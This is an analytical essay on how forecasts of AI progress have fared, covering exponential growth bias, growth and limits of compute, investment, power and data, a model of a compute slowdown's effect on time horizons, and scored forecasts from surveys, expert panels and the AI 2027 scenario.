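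Growth in spending is probably one thing the forecasts left out. Participants also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, and Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups put it at only about $100 million to $180 million. If the most expensive run in 2022 cost $10 million, spending would have to grow by only a third a year to reach $100 million by 2030. For training compute to keep growing fourfold a year on that budget, each dollar would have to buy three times as much computation each year, far faster than chips improve. Cotra expected a run to cross $1 billion as early as 2025.

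This is the most direct evidence of neglect in the tournament, and it concerns the same inputs as the neglect explanation. Still, some participants had apparently considered faster growth and decided against it. A commenter on the post who consulted the tournament's full report found that experts had begun with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while superforecasters raised theirs a little. The report also includes participants' arguments for low figures.

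### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

A more basic problem is what psychologists call exponential growth bias, the tendency to continue an exponential series as though it were closer to a straight line. Someone who sees 1, 4 and 16 may add 12 again and guess 28, when the next number at the same growth rate is 64. The error grows with every further step.

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. They asked participants to extend growing series of numbers and graphs by intuition, and often about two thirds gave answers less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same bias in household finances in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). People tend to underestimate both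 how much savings will grow and the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments, and households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less. At 7% interest, $100 grows to about $761 in 30 years, but only to $310 without compounding.

These experiments tested intuition, but a trained forecaster can use a calculator or a logarithmic chart. The MATH forecasts also don't look like straight-line extrapolations. Hypermind's forecasters expected scores of 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so they predicted acceleration. These increases are fairly similar steps along the S-shaped curve. The forecasters predicted roughly the right shape for a rising benchmark score but badly underestimated how fast it would rise.

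The bias fits the spending forecasts better than the test-score forecasts, since spending can multiply year after year, while a score cannot exceed 100%. But forecasters may have guessed low for other reasons, such as doubting that any company would spend so much. In the climate forecasts, the same participants found a reason to expect growth and predicted too much of it. None of the contests tested participants for the bias, so we can only guess whether it contributed to their errors.

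### Memory and the selection of misses

People remember the MATH forecast better than the robustness forecast, which was too high, and this can make past forecasters seem more uniformly cautious than they were. Later accounts can also oversimplify the evidence. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that AI experts and superforecasters both underpredicted progress in Steinhardt's experiment. But Steinhardt's first-year evidence about experts came from informal conversations and his own expectations. When experts made formal forecasts in the 2022 tournament, he judged that they did better than the superforecasters.

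Selection can also favor forecasts that were too high. *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025, mostly overestimated AI, and noted that people who publish such predictions are more likely to expect impressive results in the near term. However, selective memory can't explain the misses on MATH, MMLU and the tournament, because participants recorded those forecasts in advance.

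### How much of the error neglect explains

Leaving out growth probably explains much of the first MMLU miss and the following year's Hypermind forecast, and it is the most natural explanation for the low spending figures for 2030. It explains little of the first MATH miss, the most dramatic one, because the trend visible in 2021 was nearly flat. The Olympiad question was about a yes-or-no event, so there was no score to extrapolate, though a forecaster who expected more spending and better methods might have given gold a higher chance. Some of the worst answers in the 2022 survey came from respondents who didn't know what AI could already do.

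The premise that leaving out growth caused much of the past underprediction is therefore only partly right. It has most support for forecasts of money and compute, and less for forecasts of how a new method would affect results on a particular test. Forecasts that included growth could still be too low. The *Biological Anchors* report, for example, set the growth rate too low. Extending the MATH trend would have given a forecast that was far too low for 2022 and, after adding Minerva's score to the trend, one that was 15 points too high for 2023.

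## Whether compute, investment and efficiency will keep growing

The inputs to AI were still growing fast in late 2026, and most known limits allow another year or two of growth at the present pace. The case for continued growth after about 2028 is much weaker.

### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI publishes most of the measurements.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5-fold | November 2026 |
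| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | November 2026 |
| Total installed AI computing capacity | 3.3-fold | January 2026 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | October 2026 |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49-fold | November 2026 |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 1.49-fold annual gain in compute per dollar, this implies that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. Rising spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in compute. The fivefold figure is less certain for the newest models, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' training runs after early 2025.

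Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025.

The chip industry as a whole is growing more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to *Trends in AI*. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in the installed total higher, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow to the same rate, because a total can't grow faster than the additions to it forever.

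Counting only the operations chips can perform may understate the growth in useful capacity, because running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold.

The price of a given capability is falling faster than any of these inputs is growing. Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year in September 2026, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated it at 5- to 10-fold a year for a given benchmark score. Prices also depend on competition and hardware, so neither figure measures algorithmic efficiency directly, and estimates of how fast that efficiency is improving vary widely. Continued efficiency gains depend on research, which uses compute for experiments, so slower growth in compute could slow them too.

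### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build much of the world's AI infrastructure. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026, from accounts going back to 2023, that their combined capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If these trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the five together will no longer be able to pay for the buildout from what their businesses bring in. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow when Epoch AI did the calculation. On trend, Alphabet's will do so in early 2027, Meta's in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft's in the third quarter of 2028.

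A company that crosses the line has to raise money elsewhere, but this limits spending less than it might seem to. All five companies are profitable, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by issuing shares.

Lenders have also been willing to back much younger companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, part of a programme the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on compute. However,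 the guarantees tie much of the borrowing to the finite credit of a few large suppliers.

All this borrowing depends on expected revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic still lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

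The spending commitments in Anthropic's regulatory filing would also pay for growth at the present rate only until about 2028. The company expects to spend over $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion before the end of 2030. Its compute spending is now about $40 billion a year, and if that kept growing fourfold a year, it would use up the $448 billion in about two years. Anthropic can sign more contracts, so the commitments are a floor on its spending.

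### Chips, power and building time

A lack of demand for compute isn't limiting the buildout. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their compute faster than the chip industry has grown by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for chip sales, they would need all of it by about spring 2029. Other companies want chips too, so supply would limit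 the two labs' growth before then.

Once a few companies use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving at their present rate. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027, already almost 1% of world output, would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

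Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates how long projects of each size take from planning to use. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying them takes about half a year. A data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years, and a new chip factory, needed once investment reaches around $300 billion, takes four to five. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for one ten times larger, so each tenfold increase adds about a year. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of 2030 as the trend alone implies.

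That forecast assumed OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. A year later, the company's spending had tripled, so the slowdown had not appeared. This only partly tests the forecast, because the longest delays start at scales no company has reached.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated in 2024 that chip production could support a single training run of up to about 9×10²⁹ operations by 2030, with a range from 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5×10²⁶. If the largest run grew fivefold each year from there, it would pass the low end of the range in late 2028, the central estimate in early 2030 and the high end in 2031.

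Power has to grow nearly as fast as computing. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. If both then tripled their capacity every year, together they would need about 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That is about three times the peak demand of New York State, which Epoch AI puts at around 31 gigawatts. OpenAI expects to grow a little more slowly. It has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and reaching 12 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025.

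Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two. Capacity for 2028 therefore depends largely on projects already under way. Meta's Hyperion site, for instance, should have more than twice the computing power of today's largest data centre by January 2028.

Local opposition could lengthen those times. *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, quotes a New York Times report that protests over electricity prices, water and environmental damage had made data centres an issue ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. Nobody has estimated when such opposition might limit growth. A town that rejects a data centre may only move it elsewhere, so the delay matters most if many places refuse at once.

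### Data and the length of training runs

Because training data usually grows along with the model, increasing compute fivefold each year requires roughly 2.2 times as much data each year. The supply of text grows far more slowly. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by 50% by 2030, although images, video and audio might triple the usable total. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that limits on text data and compute will take effect after that year.

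The time that a training run takes has its own limit, and a short calculation gives it. Suppose a developer wants a model ready on a certain date and starts training *L* years before. A longer run does more computation, in proportion to *L*. But starting earlier means using older chips and methods, which are worse by a factor of e^(−*gL*), where *g* is the rate at which the two improve together. The result is proportional to:

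*L* × e^(−*gL*)

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's result from the same rates. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029.

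If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers used more chips at once. Runs would reach their best length sooner if methods improved faster. If methods improve sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, the best length is under six months. On the same trend, runs would have reached that length in early 2026.

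### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. They begin by assuming that the horizon *H* depends only on effective compute:

*H* = *f*(*A* × *C*)

Here *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Next, they assume that efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

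growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If *E* stopped growing, progress would slow as *A* rose. For efficiency to improve at a constant rate, *E*^λ and *A*^β must grow equally fast, which gives:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

The researchers then suppose that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate, *g*. Effective compute therefore grows at (1 + λ/β) × *g*. If γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute, the final result is:

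growth rate of *H* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which under these assumptions means that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving compute growth halves horizon growth. The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from other work. With those values, each doubling of compute brings about 0.9 doublings of the horizon, and nearly half of that gain comes from the experiments.

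A test of whether γ is constant used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed growth would continue at the 2029–30 rate afterwards. In their forecast, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Models reach a 50% horizon of one week two years later than under simple extrapolation. They reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than under simple extrapolation.

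A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more doublings remain when it starts. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and its growth rate halves when a milestone is still six doublings away. Those six doublings then take seven years instead of three and a half. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs at least two more doublings to reach the same milestone, and each adds seven months to the delay.

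The delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven when the researchers let γ decline with scale, as the flattening suggests it might. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, since halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

The most important assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance compute limits would not prevent such a loop. The proportional rule also fits recent years imperfectly, because horizons have lengthened faster since 2023 without a matching increase in the measured growth rate of training compute.

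The spending plans are also out of date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a figure of $750 billion for OpenAI's compute commitments in September 2026. Newer plans may postpone the slowdown, so its projected date is less reliable than the way the delay grows.

### Do forecasts already allow for the limits?

A slowdown would make extrapolated forecasts too high. If a forecaster extends the horizon's seven-month doubling time to the end of 2030, but the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the horizon will double about 2.6 fewer times than she expects, and her forecast will be about six times too high.

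Epoch AI has written about these limits since 2024, and some forecasters account for them. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, for example, forecasts that the economic trends will slow by default. Investment analysts also expect a slowdown. Their consensus, reported in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, is that spending by the largest data-centre companies will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. With flat spending, new computing power would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year.

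Other forecasts assume the trends will continue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, extrapolates compute growth to the end of the decade after examining the possible bottlenecks and judging that each can probably be overcome. Someone who only extends METR's line also assumes continued growth, but without examining those bottlenecks, because the line contains no information about power plants or debt.

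Predictions of a slowdown have a poor record so far. In January 2022 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised policymakers to expect slower growth in the use of computing power, but training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. More recently, analysts underestimated AI capital spending for 2026. Their consensus was roughly $485 billion in January and about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Vanguard's chart gives $416 billion for 2025, so the January consensus implied growth of less than 20%, while extending the usual 70% a year would have given $707 billion. The two sources may not count the same companies, but the gap between the January consensus and the trend is too large for that to explain much of it.

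The flat line they now draw from 2027 may repeat the same mistake, or it may turn out right, since $1.1 trillion is far harder to double than $416 billion. Assuming a flat line instead of continued growth makes little difference to a forecast that runs only to the end of 2027, because the companies have already ordered or begun building much of the capacity. For a 2030 forecast, that assumption could decide whether the result is too high or too low.

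## How forecasters who extrapolate have done since 2025

Several groups have recorded forecasts since the trends became easy to look up. Those who follow AI most closely no longer mostly underestimate progress, and they have sometimes overestimated it. A broader panel of experts and superforecasters has still mostly underestimated it.

### Benchmark scores in 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter on AI, surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. It recruited them mainly through the newsletter and posts on X, so most probably already followed the subject. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a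 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

Five of the questions were about the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, which changed some of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
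| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code that the model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts these errors on a common scale. Respondents expected about half of the actual capability gain on Cybench and about three quarters of the gain on OSWorld. On SWE-bench they expected about twice the actual gain, counting from o3's score, so the largest errors in the two directions were about equal in size.

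Answering late helped forecasters on FrontierMath. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 275 of the 413 people on its survey's leaderboard answered after the o3 announcement. By then, the FrontierMath score had already jumped from 2% to 24%. Ajeya Cotra answered a week before the announcement, and FrontierMath was the one benchmark she didn't overestimate. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly all the others, but she still finished third in the survey.

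A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two main reasons the forecasts missed. Some respondents neglected the trend in past scores and wrote that the test looked hard. Others considered the trend but lowered their forecasts because they wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

On SWE-bench, respondents argued that the new reasoning models suited coding tasks, that companies were training specifically for this test, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 81%. Some problems may have remained too hard. All the models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved only 87% of its problems, so the median forecast implied that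 a single model would do slightly better than all of them combined.

The best sign that extrapolation helped comes from forecasts of the RE-Bench score. The result fell between 0.9 and 1.2, and respondents who forecast in that range relied somewhat more on past rates of improvement than the others did. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and those who forecast 1.2 or more argued that companies would optimise for such tasks. However, the extrapolations differed, and it wasn't always clear what data they used. The result may also be too low, since it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems.

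Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Three members of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st. They did well on Cybench, where the median respondent's forecast was too low, and did worst on SWE-bench or RE-Bench, where their own forecasts were too high.

The survey covers a single year and only people interested enough to take it. Its five results aren't independent, because the same few models improved on all the tests. Among respondents, neglect seems to have mostly ended on benchmarks, although they underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half.

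### What a broader panel expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. Its experts are much more cautious than AI Digest's respondents. Their median date for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation is 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

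Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, and when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The longest so far was 1.5 hours.

The answers can be compared with a mechanical extrapolation. About 8.4 months remained in the year, enough for 1.2 doublings at seven months each, which would take a horizon of 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours. The published doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend.

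| Forecast | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2026 match the older published doubling time of seven months. They are far below what the 131-day doubling time implies, which METR had published in January for models released since 2023. The panelists may not have extended the older trend, though. They could have guessed that the horizon would a little more than double by December, or used a faster trend and allowed for a slowdown. The median of their answers could also match the older trend even if none of them used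 it.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. The experts were forecasting the longest horizon of the year, so their median can now be at most about 18 minutes too high, unless METR revises that measurement, but it could be too low by any amount. It will probably prove too low, because developers have released stronger models since May. The size of the error will be harder to establish, because METR's November revision changed the tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

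The experts' date for an eight-hour horizon is harder to reconcile with any published trend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings. The median forecasts imply that this will take three to four years, or roughly one doubling every two and a half to three years, compared with seven months on the slower of METR's trends. The compute slowdown discussed earlier doesn't explain the gap, because it would start to have an effect around 2028, after a seven-month doubling time had already taken the horizon past eight hours.

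Doubts about measurement might explain some of it. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 32 to 48 hours. METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A panelist who doubted that METR would have long enough tasks could reasonably name a later year. If most panelists did not have this doubt, their dates are the clearest example of neglect since 2025.

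In an earlier wave of the panel, from November and December 2025, experts forecast an input to AI, the combined capacity of the world's largest data centres. The median expert expected it to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is growth of about 17% a year, and it falls within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. These data centres also do ordinary computing, which grows more slowly than AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone would pass 92 gigawatts by the end of 2028 if both tripled their capacity every year. The experts must have expected AI's growth to slow sharply, or not considered how much power it would take.

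In the same survey wave, experts forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

That miss is less informative than it seems, because earlier scores gave forecasters hardly any trend to extend. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had each solved just one, three different problems in all, and GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of them had. So ignoring a visible trend can't be the whole reason the experts underpredicted.

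### When AI would match the superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about future events. Early in 2026, the panel also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and xAI and Google DeepMind also had systems at that level. The panel's forecasts are technically still open because they were about when AI would beat the superforecasters, and these systems have only matched them. One superforecaster on the panel had expected the last improvements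 to be "brutally hard". But for the experts' date to be right, AI would have to stay near parity for more than three years.

Superforecasters had recently seemed far ahead of AI systems on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which depend more on judgment than questions generated from data do. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, put them almost 50% ahead of the nearest AI system in accuracy on those questions. By July, Cassi AI's system ranked above the median superforecaster on the same type of question.

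The comparison with humans has a weakness that some panelists noticed in advance. Superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones. The institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Superforecasters who predicted an early date often cited features of the test. They noted that many questions were about weather, sport and financial data, and that with several systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass by luck. The group whose date was most accurate therefore based its forecast partly on how the test worked, and some of its members didn't think that passing would mean much.

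### A straight line for the capabilities index

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the highest ECI score at the end of the year would be 169. The highest score at the time was 154, and it had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast was almost a pure extrapolation. Epoch AI later fit a trend to the top scores since September 2024 and found a rise of 14 points a year. Extending that rate from Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, gives nearly the same forecast, just under 169.

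The straight line from 154 in mid-January to 169 at the end of December has held up well so far. It passes 166 in late October. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and on 23 October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the top of the index by the time Hong (2026) wrote *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

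An error of a point or two in either direction would be weak evidence about the quality of Cotra's forecast, because index scores for the same model can differ by that much. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart give it 166, and two points is nearly two months of progress. Epoch AI also re-estimated the index in November. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which is meant to give better-justified uncertainty ranges. The fairest test of the forecast would be whether the best model gained 15 points during the year on a single version of the index.

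Cotra's other January forecasts were less accurate. By early March, her forecast for the 50% time horizon looked too low. She had also listed ten concrete tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the first five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the others. When she reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

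A rough count gives a similar figure. Her probabilities implied about five successes by December. By mid-August, AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel, and she thought the mathematics behind a publishable research paper had been achieved "in spirit". That is four of the five expected successes in about 60% of the forecast period, or a third faster than forecast. Two AI models helped her with the scoring, and several of the judgments are debatable. She also points out that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

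The ECI averages over many tests, so it can stay on its trend line while particular abilities improve faster than forecast. AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while progress in organising events and making videos roughly matched them.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some people who knew the trends expected progress to become much faster than the trends implied. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in August 2025 that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, almost two doublings less. Progress did speed up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025 against roughly 210 days historically, but by much less than in the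 eight-hour scenario. He hadn't presented eight hours as his median, so the shortfall is weaker evidence of bias than a failed forecast would be.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario includes many numerical predictions and depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, the project graded the predictions for 2025. It calculated a pace for each quantity by dividing how fast it changed in reality by how fast it changed in the scenario. For example, if a change that takes eight months in the scenario took a year in reality, the pace is two thirds.

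The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. That figure is an average over categories of prediction. The mean for the 15 individual predictions is higher, at 75%, and the median is 84%, because seven of them were about compute, which mostly grew as predicted. The scenario overestimated progress elsewhere, most clearly on SWE-bench, where it predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached only 74.5%.

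The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Progress was also behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their starting level had been too high, which is a separate error from misjudging the growth rate.

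In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and estimated that real progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The group had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the poor ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the new estimate doesn't necessarily mean that reality was catching up.

The authors chose the measures and how to average them, though they did so publicly and reported results that went against them. More fundamentally, a scenario is one detailed story and may not match its authors' median forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms the best human coders, while their model at the time gave December 2028. He had moved his date later to allow for unidentified mistakes in the model, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right. The grading is therefore good evidence that the scenario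 was too fast, but weaker evidence that its authors' median forecasts were too early.

### What repeated revisions reveal

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2030 or 2040, but it is possible to check how forecasters change it. Let *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ be someone's successive expected values for the same quantity. If she uses everything she knows each time, then:

expected value of (*F*₃ − *F*₂), given what she knew at *F*₂ = 0

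As with surprises, a forecaster who expects to revise upward should have done so already. She already knows her last revision, so it shouldn't help anyone predict her next one. Suppose she forecasts a time horizon for a fixed date and raises her forecast each quarter, from 10 hours to 12, then 14, then 16. If this pattern is reliable, she should expect to raise it to 18 next quarter, so she would do better to forecast 18 now. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is making errors it could have predicted.

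A few revisions in the same direction are weak evidence that a forecaster is biased. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely and independent, four in a row will all go the same way one time in eight. An unbiased forecaster's revisions can also be more likely to go one way than the other. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening each month, she expects to wait ten months. Each month that passes without the event makes her expected date one month later, but if the event happens in the first month, it comes nine months earlier than she expected. The 90% chance of the small revision balances the 10% chance of the large one, so she has no bias even though nine out of ten of her revisions go the same way.

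If news reaches some members of a forecasting group months before others, the group's average forecast will drift in one direction for a while, even when each member responds sensibly to what she has heard. Outsiders can then predict the group's next revision because news spreads slowly, not necessarily because the members neglected a trend.

The expert panel has so far answered the same question about AI's impact twice, in summer 2025 and in April and May 2026. The question uses a scale of technological importance on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecast barely changed. Some participants changed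 their forecasts by more than one level, with 15% going up and 11% going down.

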